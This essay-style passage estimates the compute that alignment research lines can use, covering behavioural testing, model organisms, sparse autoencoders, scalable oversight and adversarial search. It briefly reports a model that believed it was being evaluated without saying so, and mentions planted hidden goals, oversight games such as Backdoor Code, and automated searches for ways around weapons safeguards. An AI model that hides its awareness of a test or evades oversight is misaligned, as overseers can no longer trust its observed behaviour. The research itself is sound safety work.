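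Staff answers alone are not enough to show what holds the research back. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. At the time, METR estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice the old rate. Questions about compute have an added problem, because teams know their answers may affect their budgets.

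The lab can check the answers by doubling a few teams' compute for a quarter, ideally choosing the teams at random from those that made a good case. The scheduler's logs will show whether the teams used the extra compute, and a colleague from another team can judge whether they learned anything from it. The table gives invented results for three teams that each started with 10,000 GPU-hours a week.

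| Team | What it said it would do with twice the compute | Hours used per week, before and after | Unread results, before and after | Likely constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Run six experiments that are ready to start | 9,500 → 19,000 | One week's worth → one week's worth | Compute |
| B | Run eight experiments that are ready to start | 9,500 → 18,000 | Two weeks' worth → seven weeks' worth | People to interpret results |
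| C | Repeat earlier experiments | 5,500 → 6,000 | None → none | Ideas, or people to set up experiments |

Teams A and B gave similar answers and used similar amounts of compute, so a lab looking only at its chip logs would treat them alike. Team A should keep the extra chips if its new results are worth more than other uses of the chips. Team B needs another researcher first, and Team C could give up some of its original allotment without losing much. The lab should repeat the exercise every few months, because a better coding agent can quickly shift a team's shortage from staff to chips.

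## Adding up what each line of research could use

Doubling a team's compute for three months shows how much the team can use now. A budget for several years also has to allow for team growth and for projects that haven't started yet. One way to estimate that budget is to work out how much compute an experiment takes in each line of alignment research, how that amount rises with the size of the model under study, and how many such experiments would be worth running.

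### The price of an experiment

The price depends mostly on how many parameters (numbers adjusted during training) the model has and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and running a finished model takes about 2. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, and an H100 chip reaches 30% of its peak speed in training but only 10% when generating text. Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on one, but the chip does that arithmetic at a third of the speed, so it processes about 1.8 million tokens an hour either way.

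Pretraining this model on 30 trillion tokens would take about 17 million GPU-hours, which would cost $34 million at $2 an hour. The estimates below use the same example model and price. Their token counts are assumptions, so the estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. They are still accurate enough to distinguish a project that needs hundreds of GPU-hours from one that needs millions.

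### Theory, behavioural tests and flawed models

Theory is easy to price: while humans do it, it needs hardly any compute, however large the newest model is.

In behavioural testing, researchers put a model in a situation, such as one where it could cheat unobserved, and record what it does. A study with 10,000 trials of 20,000 tokens each takes about 110 GPU-hours. Looking for rare failures takes much more compute. If a model misbehaves once in a million trials, a lab needs about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. Those trials take 34,000 GPU-hours at 20,000 tokens each, and 1.7 million if each is a long agent task of a million tokens.

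Behavioural testing could therefore absorb a lot of compute, as long as the trials resemble real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. If a model recognises a test, researchers will learn little from another million trials about how it behaves elsewhere.

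Researchers also give models a flaw on purpose, such as a hidden goal, so that they know the right answer when they test a method for finding flaws. They call these models *model organisms*, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study, and usually make them by training an existing small model a little further. With 100 million tokens, this takes about 5 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 56 for the example model. Even 1,000 organisms made from the example model, each with a billion tokens of extra training, would need only about 560,000 GPU-hours. It is harder to tell whether an artificial flaw behaves like one that arises by accident, and making more organisms the same way won't settle that. Flaws introduced during pretraining may be more realistic, but introducing them takes far more compute.

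### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known case for giving alignment research enormous amounts of compute comes from interpretability. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Many researchers think concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. A model seems to have more concepts than a layer has numbers, so the directions overlap slightly, and researchers can't read off one concept per number.

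A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate the concepts. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Its decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the few that aren't. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

where λ sets how much the second term counts. That term pushes the autoencoder to explain each token with only a few features, and these often match a concept that people recognise.

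In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. One feature they found responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Training compute was proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, and the loss (the sum above) fell smoothly as compute rose. But many features in the larger autoencoders were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

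| Features | Share dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest autoencoder had 29 million more features than the middle one, but only about 9 million more live ones. The team expected better training methods to reduce this waste. They also thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in all layers, and they expected that finding them all would take more compute than training the model had.

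A calculation for the example model shows how that could be true. Suppose the model has 80 layers with 10,000 activations each. An autoencoder with 34 million features then has about 670 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the model itself. Training one for every layer, on 8 billion tokens each, would take about 14% of the model's training compute. With ten times as many features and tokens, it would take 14 times the model's training compute, or about 240 million GPU-hours. That would cost nearly $500 million, within the range estimated earlier for all of Anthropic's safety research in the third quarter of 2026.

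Published projects have been much smaller. Google DeepMind (2024) built Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of autoencoders, using about 15% of the compute that went into training Gemma 2 9B, one of the models the collection covers. Gemma 2 9B has 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 trillion tokens, so 15% is roughly 60,000 GPU-hours, or $120,000. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. At ordinary cloud prices, storing that much for a month would cost more than the compute.

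The successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes autoencoders that span several layers. The compute needed to train these would normally grow with the square of the number of layers, so going from the 26 layers of the 1-billion-parameter model to the 62 of the largest would multiply it by 5.7. The team found a way to make the growth roughly linear, which reduces the factor to 2.4. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders, which follow a computation through all the layers, only for the two smallest models.

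### How researchers rate the method now

McDougall and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on how to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder. A lab can spend compute on lowering the loss without knowing how much the improvement matters. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose team spent most of 2024 on the method, describes this problem in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team worked to improve some "pretty mediocre metrics", and Nanda doesn't think they learned much in the first half of that year. In another case he describes, more elaborate methods were useless, but subtracting the difference in a model's activations on a single pair of prompts worked and took almost no compute.

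DeepMind's team has since moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly to break models down completely into interpretable parts, and now favours work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Neither team has abandoned sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents a new variant.

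Some researchers now doubt that they need autoencoders at all. Autoencoders were built in large part because a model's own neurons, the individual units inside its layers, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a related model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that a judge model given such a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

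Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. In *Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

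If neurons are good enough, interpretability needs far less training compute and more inference compute. The example model would have about 3.2 million neurons. An AI agent of the same size that spent 100,000 tokens studying each one would use about 180,000 GPU-hours, less than a thousandth of the compute needed for the full set of autoencoders.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model has a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest but needs only about twenty times as many neurons, a smaller share of its total. The amount to interpret therefore seems to grow more slowly than the model. Outsiders don't know whether the results apply to the labs' unpublished designs, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty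 of Interpretability*.

Other new methods still need a lot of training. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description, so the compute needed grows at least in proportion to the model's size. Training a pair for one layer of the example model would take about 17,000 GPU-hours, assuming 100 million activations and descriptions of 100 tokens. A lab that did this for six layers of ten model versions would use about a million GPU-hours.

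### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight research aims to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger system. In debate, the best-known method, two strong models argue for different answers and a weaker model or a person picks the winner. Each debate takes little compute, but studying how well debate works requires many pairings of judges and debaters, because the result depends on both. Twenty models in each role make 400 pairings. At 1,000 debates per pairing and 10,000 tokens per debate, the study takes about 2,200 GPU-hours if every model is as large as the example.

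*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) had models of different abilities play four oversight games and rated them with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player who is 400 points ahead can expect to score about 91%. It then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseer was 400 points weaker in general ability. The estimates allowed for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still.

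| Game | Oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. Engels and colleagues fitted a model in which an AI's skill at a game rises with its general ability only in a middle range. Below that range the AI can't do the task, and above it the AI has no room to improve. Using compute to make the overseer more capable therefore helps only within that range.

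The best method may also change with the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with having two models work through their disagreement together. The collaborative procedure was 6.3% better for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for stronger ones. These figures come from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and judge strength made no significant difference with another pair. Researchers would have to repeat such comparisons as models improve, which is a legitimate use of more compute.

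Training takes much more compute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined whether debate helps a weak judge produce better labels for training a stronger model. Using such labels to train the example model on a million debates would take about 11,000 GPU-hours, and a hundred million debates would take 1.1 million GPU-hours. Before using that much compute, a lab would want evidence that the judge is usually right on questions that people can't check.

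### Searching for failures and training against them

In adversarial search, one AI system looks for inputs that make another misbehave, and the lab then trains the second system on what the search found. This work used to be short of people, but once automated it mostly needs inference compute. Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounties combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system met this goal in October 2026. That work is about misuse by customers, but a search for misaligned behaviour would need a similar amount of compute.

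Finding new failures takes more compute as training makes them rarer. If one attempt in 10,000 finds a failure and each attempt takes 5,000 tokens, a new failure takes about 28 GPU-hours to find. Once training has made failures a hundred times rarer, each takes 2,800 GPU-hours, and a set of 1,000 takes 2.8 million. A clever search does better than random attempts, but it will probably also need more compute as failures become rarer. The lab also needs a separate search, whose results it never trains on, to check that training removed the fault and didn't just teach the model to avoid the cases the first search could find.

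### Whether safety methods should scale with compute

The essay *The Sweet Lesson* argues that solutions to AI safety should get better as compute grows. Its title refers to "The Bitter Lesson", in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that general methods that use more compute tend to beat methods built on human expertise. The essay applies this idea to most of the lines of research above. For example, a longer debate should make a judge more confident that the winner is honest, and interpretability with more compute should explain more of a model, starting with the most important parts.

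The argument holds only if the method is safe in the ideal limit it approaches with unlimited compute. Theorists can study that limit, for instance by asking whether honesty wins a perfectly played debate, while experimenters check whether real systems come close enough for the theory to apply. Theoretical work takes little compute, and its results can help researchers decide how to spend a large experimental budget.

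A method can use more compute and improve on its own measure without reducing risk. One reader of the essay gives the example of training a model to score well on a reward model. The score keeps rising, but the true quality of the answers eventually falls. A larger reward model narrows this gap. So extra compute could make the answers worse if it goes to more training against the reward model, but could help if it goes to making the reward model larger.

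Natural language autoencoders are an even clearer case. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on a small open model in which the autoencoders started out with implausible descriptions. After training, they reconstructed activations almost as accurately as normal autoencoders, but 99.3% of their statements were implausible. A lab therefore can't assume that more training for accurate reconstruction will produce true descriptions.

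Given these cases, I think the essay's recommendation can still help choose among methods, but it isn't a reason to fund one. "Scales with compute" should mean that more compute improves a result the method wasn't trained to produce. Researchers can test this with model organisms because they know which flaws they planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents given the team's tool did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. A lab could repeat that test at several training budgets and stop adding compute when it no longer helps the agents find more flaws.

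### The budget

The table below collects the estimates. Only the figure for the present scale of interpretability research comes from a published project, Gemma Scope. The ceilings are for one thorough programme on the example model and total about 7.4 million GPU-hours, or $15 million, which is less than half of what pretraining the model would take.

By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's safety research used $300 million to $600 million of compute in one quarter, 20 to 40 times as much as this programme. Anthropic could have used the difference well, since its figure covers more than alignment, its models may be much larger than the example, and a lab studies many versions of each model and has many failed runs. But the gap suggests that a lab can't fill a budget of that size with more studies of the usual kind. It would need a few very expensive projects, such as the full set of autoencoders,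 and each would have to be justified separately.

| Line of research | Present scale, one project (GPU-hours) | Plausible ceiling (GPU-hours) | What stops it from using more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Almost none | Almost none | Ideas and people |
| Behavioural testing | 110 | 1.7 million | Trials that don't resemble real use, and models that recognise tests |
| Model organisms | 5 to 56 per organism | 560,000 | Doubt that planted flaws behave like natural ones |
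| Interpretability | 60,000 | 1.2 million, or 240 million for a full set of autoencoders | No agreed measure of quality, and cheaper methods that often work as well |
| Scalable oversight | 2,200 | 1.1 million | Too few questions where researchers can tell whether the judge was right |
| Adversarial search and training | 28,000 | 2.8 million | Rising cost per failure, and fixes that cover only what the search can find |

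## Estimating the return on more compute

A lab deciding whether to give alignment research a larger share of its compute needs to estimate how much more it would learn. Doubling the compute would probably less than double what the lab learns, because the number of people designing experiments and interpreting results wouldn't double too. Economists describe this response with an *elasticity*, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. An elasticity of 1 would mean proportionate gains, which would make a larger share easy to defend. Plausible guesses for AI research in general run from about 0.3 to 0.7, but nobody has measured the elasticity for alignment research.

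### Formulas for research output

A production function is a formula for the output that a given set of inputs yields. One of the simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function. For research with labour *L* and compute *C*, it might be

research output = *k* × *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *k* is a constant and the exponents are the elasticities. Tadepalli used the same formula for software progress at Anthropic. The exponents are Ryan Greenblatt's, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about how much one of Anthropic's models speeds up the company's own staff. They add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles output. Doubling compute alone raises output by 37%, and ten times the compute multiplies it by 2.8.

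Greenblatt chose these exponents by judgement rather than fitting them to data. He also finds compute exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would change the 2.8 to 2.0 or 5.0. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. His *L* measures how fast everyone works, not how many people there are. Doubling the staff adds less than doubling everyone's speed, so using headcount for *L* would overestimate the benefit of hiring.

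The Cobb-Douglas function also fixes how well compute can stand in for labour. A more general formula, the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), leaves this open:

research output = *k* × (0.45 × *C*^*r* + 0.55 × *L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), with *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

*C* and *L* are multiples of their present levels, so both start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so a lab can make up for a shortage of researchers with chips, for instance by trying every setting instead of working out which one to try. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function.

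The table shows what happens to output when compute rises and labour stays fixed.

| Compute | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.68 | 2.82 | 3.89 |
| 100 times | 1.80 | 7.94 | 25.5 |

The gains in the first column have an upper limit. With σ at 0.5, the formula is equivalent to assuming that 45% of the time behind each result is spent waiting for chips and 55% waiting for people. Ten times the chips would cut the first part from 0.45 to 0.045, so each result would take 0.595 of the time it used to and the lab would get 1.68 times as many. Unlimited chips would cut the first part to zero but leave the 0.55, so output could never exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8 times its present level.

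If a lab is considering doubling its safety compute, σ has little effect on the estimated return. The weight on compute matters more, since Greenblatt's alternative exponents give a gain from doubling of 23% to 62%. For a commitment that lasts several years, σ matters a great deal, because compute can grow much more than twofold in that time. If a lab's fleet grows 2.6-fold a year, a constant safety share provides ten times the compute in less than two and a half years.

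All three columns assume that doubling a lab's people and chips would double what it learns. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a project also needs ways to divide, coordinate and recombine the work, and that today's tools limit how much effort it can absorb at once. Real returns could therefore be lower than those in the table.

### A formula for safety research

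Gan offers a formula for safety research in particular:

*y*(*s*) = ½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

Here *s* is the share of all compute that goes to safety research, and *y* is the speed of learning relative to its speed at a 5% share. The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab learns by studying models already in use. The second half stands for learning that needs dedicated compute and has diminishing returns.

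| Safety share | Speed of learning | Months to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 2.08 | 3.9 |

The last column follows from another of Gan's assumptions, about how quickly safety knowledge reduces the risk that people lose control of a model of given ability. Moving from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and moving from 5% to 25% by about 62%.

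These numbers depend on two parameters that Gan assumed rather than estimated: the share of learning that needs no compute and the exponent on the rest. Gan set both to one half. Moving from 5% to 25% would nearly double the speed of learning if only a fifth of it needed no compute, but would increase the speed by only 25% if four fifths needed none.

Near a 5% share, Gan's formula has an elasticity of 0.25, well below Greenblatt's 0.45. Most of the gap comes from the half of learning that doesn't depend on compute. The half that does has an elasticity of 0.5, which is close to Greenblatt's figure, but both are guesses, so their closeness doesn't confirm either. In Gan's formula, a lab with no compute still learns at half speed, whereas in a Cobb-Douglas formula it learns nothing. Gan's formula fits alignment research better in this respect, because theory needs hardly any compute.

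### Can compute replace researchers?

Economists have estimated how easily capital and labour can replace each other across the wider economy. The figures Davidson gives in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* correspond to σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. With σ in that range, ten times the compute in the example above would multiply output by 1.6 to 2.6, and the ceiling would be between 1.6 and 54.

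It is doubtful that these figures apply to AI. If compute and labour were strong complements, AI companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, because they would soon have had all they could use. Instead, they have spent a growing share. The low figures could still be right if experiments have grown along with models, because a lab with far more compute than before may still have enough for only a few experiments near the size of its best model.

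Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested both views in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will raise its compute per employee by σ%. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate σ from how the companies' compute per employee changed as compute got cheaper.

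When they counted compute in the ordinary way, they found a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its newest models, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding compute or labour is no use without more of the other. The results differ because the price of a single operation fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

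In the running example, ten times the compute multiplies output by 4.2 if σ is 2.58. If σ is zero and the two inputs were already in balance, the extra compute adds nothing to output. An alignment team might face both situations at once, with studies of small models closer to the first and studies of the lab's largest model closer to the second.

The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because the fixed ratio holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Their headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and they pieced together many of the wages from job postings and similar sources.

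Later work hasn't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the result as inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu are co-authors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves it out of the model.

### How much compute contributed at Anthropic

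Tadepalli used Greenblatt's formula to argue that AI deserves less than half the credit for Anthropic's acceleration, not the 80% that METR gave it. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, a sensible company also gives them *K* times the compute. Progress then speeds up by

*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. According to Barlark's summary, applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the whole acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% unexplained. If Anthropic's progress doubled, these shares correspond to factors of 1.36 for AI, 1.28 for compute and 1.15 for everything else.

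The biggest weakness is that Tadepalli infers the rise in research compute from what a sensible company would do, not from records of what Anthropic did. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli points out that this doesn't rule out growth in research compute. A large rise in research compute is plausible, since You found that Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year.

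That growth rate also suggests that the formula is incomplete. With an exponent of 0.45, four times the research compute would make progress 1.9 times as fast, even without help from AI. By that formula, rapid growth in compute should have been speeding up progress dramatically for years. Something must have offset much of the gain, most likely the increasing difficulty of finding good ideas, which Greenblatt's formula deliberately leaves out.

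Besides a steep rise in the cost of extra compute, Tadepalli considers two other ways in which AI might account for the full 80%. First, Anthropic may have been slow to move chips into research, but Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that it made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year, as this explanation requires. Second, labour may matter much more than Greenblatt thinks, with an exponent of about 0.9, but spending patterns count against this. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, compute's exponent would be nearer 0.6.

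Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If the extra compute was worth buying only because AI had given researchers more ideas to test, METR could reasonably credit AI with the results. The total speedup that both sides are dividing is also uncertain. Lorica notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Over that range, a 36% share for compute could mean that it made progress anywhere from 3% to 47% faster.

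Tadepalli's argument is a good reason to think that research compute mattered at Anthropic, but it can't be used to estimate an elasticity, because it assumes one at the start.

### Measuring the elasticity for alignment research

The obvious way to estimate the return on more compute is to run an experiment. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes this case for AI research as a whole, where experts disagree sharply about whether a shortage of compute would hold back progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest assigning labour and compute at random, or surveying research managers. They also want companies to publish how they split R&D spending among people, data, experiment compute and the inference compute that AI researchers use.

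METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that a lab could adapt to measure the return on compute. Every participant got eight hours of working time for the same task, making a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. A lab adapting the pilot would give everyone the same model and vary the GPU-hours.

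A suitable task might be to find flaws that other researchers had planted in a model, because then someone can count the successes. Suppose teams with 1,000 GPU-hours find 8 of 20 flaws on average, and teams with 4,000 find 12. Then

elasticity = ln(12 ÷ 8) ÷ ln(4,000 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.29

If teams with the same budget typically differ from their average by a factor of about 1.6, the lab would need about 26 teams at each budget level to measure the elasticity to within ±0.2. The teams would use 130,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $260,000 at $2 an hour. That is less than a thousandth of the compute Anthropic's safety research may use in a quarter. The teams' time would probably cost much more than the compute.

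The lab could also estimate σ by varying team size. The table shows how much output should rise when a team gets four times the compute, calculated with the CES formula and the same weights as before.

| σ | Team of normal size | Team with four times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.51 times | 2.35 times |
| 1 | 1.87 times | 1.87 times |
| 2 | 2.10 times | 1.66 times |

If the larger teams gain more from the extra chips, people and compute are complements. If the smaller teams gain more, they are substitutes.

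An experiment like this would cover only one kind of task, with unusually clear answers. A lab could get rougher evidence on a wider range of work by doubling some teams' compute for a quarter, as described earlier, provided the colleagues who judge the results don't know which teams had the extra compute.

### Why alignment research might be different

Until someone runs such experiments, the best starting point is probably Greenblatt's range for AI research in general, adjusted for how alignment research differs.

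Some differences suggest a lower elasticity. Extra experiments help less when a person has to interpret each result, and theory gains almost nothing from more compute. The more of this work a programme contains, the lower its overall elasticity.

Extra compute may also produce more of something that researchers can count but don't especially need. Anthropic's largest sparse autoencoder had eight times as many features as the middle-sized one but only 4.3 times as many live ones, an elasticity of about 0.7. The elasticity with respect to compute would be lower if the largest autoencoder also trained for more steps. Even 0.7 would be high, but it measures live features, and the elasticity for useful knowledge about the model could be far lower.

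The main reason to expect a higher elasticity is that alignment researchers may have much less compute. Suppose a fifth of a lab's researchers work on safety and use 6% of its research compute. Each of them has about a quarter as much compute as a capability researcher. If both groups follow the same CES formula with σ at 0.5, and capability research has an elasticity of 0.45, safety research has an elasticity of about 0.77. But if σ is 2, the safety figure is only 0.29, because safety researchers have already found ways to work with less compute. Scarcity therefore raises the return on compute only if researchers' labor can't easily replace it.

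Some studies also need a minimum amount of compute, so a single elasticity describes their returns poorly. If a question can only be answered with the lab's largest model, researchers may learn nothing from the first half of the necessary compute and get the entire result from the second.

Even a low elasticity can justify a larger share, because safety research starts from so little. If a lab raises its safety share from 6% to 12% of research compute, capability research loses 6.4% of its compute and slows by about 3%, assuming an elasticity of 0.45. Safety research produces 19% more if its elasticity is 0.25, and 37% more if it is 0.45. With constant elasticities, the best division of research compute satisfies

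safety share ÷ capability share = *w* × (safety elasticity ÷ capability elasticity)

where *w* is the value of 1% more safety research relative to 1% more capability research. With elasticities of 0.25 and 0.45, a lab that valued the two equally would give safety 36% of its research compute. A 6% share would be right only for a lab that valued a 1% gain in capability research about nine times as highly as a 1% gain in safety research. If the safety elasticity were just 0.1, equal values would still imply a share of 18%. A regulator who thinks faster capability progress is harmful can't use this formula at all, since for that regulator taking compute away from capability research is a benefit in itself.

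## Parallel experiments and steps that must come in order

An elasticity describes how much more a lab learns in a given time with more compute. A lab that needs a particular answer before a release also has to know how soon it can get that answer. Ten times as many chips will rarely produce the answer ten times sooner, because some steps can't start until others finish.

Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, gives the limit:

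speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Here *s* is the serial fraction, the part of the original time that extra resources can't shorten, and *n* is the multiple of resources. Suppose a project takes 100 days and 20 of them are serial. Ten times the chips would cut the other 80 days to 8, so the project would take 28 days, a speed-up of 3.6. With a hundred times the chips, it would take 20.8 days. The project can never take less than 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 5. With σ at 0.5, the CES formula is Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 55%, which is why it gave the same kind of ceiling.

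Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same size, but researchers who get more chips often run a bigger study instead. Suppose a study takes 100 days on ten times the original number of chips, and 20 of those days are spent on serial steps. The same study would have taken 820 days on the original chips, so the lab does 8.2 times as much work in the same time. This calculation is known as Gustafson's law. More chips can therefore be much more useful to a team that wants to survey many models than to one that needs a single answer by a deadline.

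### Three reasons to wait

Some experiments can be split almost perfectly across chips. Three million short trials of a finished model, for example, can run on three chips or on three thousand. Training is harder to split because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. A run of 100,000 steps at one second each takes 28 hours. More chips can make each step faster, or let it cover more data so that the run needs fewer steps, but both gains are limited. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that more compute lets a lab run more streams of experiments at once, while shortening each stream requires better technology, such as faster chips. Long agent tasks have a similar limit. An agent that writes a million tokens at 50 tokens per second needs five and a half hours, even if a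 thousand other agents are working at the same time.

Researchers may also need one result before they can choose the next experiment. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that ran experiments to improve two recommendation systems. On one system, each round took 9 to 19 hours and the agents ran more than 60, which would take three to seven weeks back to back. About 18% of the rounds were wasted. The paper lists exploring several options in parallel as an open problem, since this would reduce the risk of waiting hours on a single option that fails.

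Doing more work in parallel in each round can reduce the number of rounds. In *W&D* (2026), AI agents researching hard questions could use several tools at once instead of one after another. They got better results in fewer turns, and did best when they searched broadly at first and narrowly later.

Understanding is often the slowest step. A researcher may work on a problem for years before seeing that everyone has been asking the wrong question, and a group may take even longer because its members have to absorb one another's ideas. More compute can get researchers a puzzling result sooner, but it does little to shorten the time they need to understand it.

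### A project as a chain of rounds

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a new training method makes models admit their mistakes or only hide them better. The table gives a made-up but fairly typical plan, in which each step depends on the one before it.

| Step | Days now | Days with ten times the chips | What the extra chips do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the tests | 10 | 10 | Nothing |
| Train ten small models to hide mistakes | 5 | 5 | Widen the step: 100 models in the same time |
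| Check that they really do hide mistakes | 5 | 5 | Nothing |
| Try 20 versions of the method, two at a time | 20 | 2 | Shorten the step: all 20 run at once |
| Study the results and choose a version | 5 | 5 | Nothing |
| Apply that version to the lab's largest model | 15 | 10 | Shorten the step somewhat |
| Look for mistakes the model still hides | 10 | 10 | Nothing |
| **Total** | **70** | **47** | |

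With ten times the chips, the lab gets its answer only 1.5 times as fast. The ten small models already train in parallel, so the extra chips would let the lab train 100 of them but wouldn't finish the first ten any earlier. The 20 versions account for 18 of the 23 days saved. People's work takes 30 days in both columns, and halving it would save 15 days without any new chips.

Running all 20 versions at once saves time, but the researchers have to choose every version before they see any results. If they run two at a time, they can use each pair's results to choose the next pair.

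### What it costs to try many branches at once

A lab can avoid waiting for an experiment's result by running every experiment that might come next at the same time. Suppose a project has five rounds of a week each, and each result determines which of three experiments comes next. Running one experiment at a time takes five runs and five weeks. To finish in one week, the lab would have to run 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 experiments and waste 116 of them. As a compromise, the lab could run each experiment alongside only its three possible successors. The project would then take three weeks and nine runs, and the lab would waste four of those runs.

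This works only if researchers can list the possible results in advance, but the results that change a field tend to be ones nobody anticipated.

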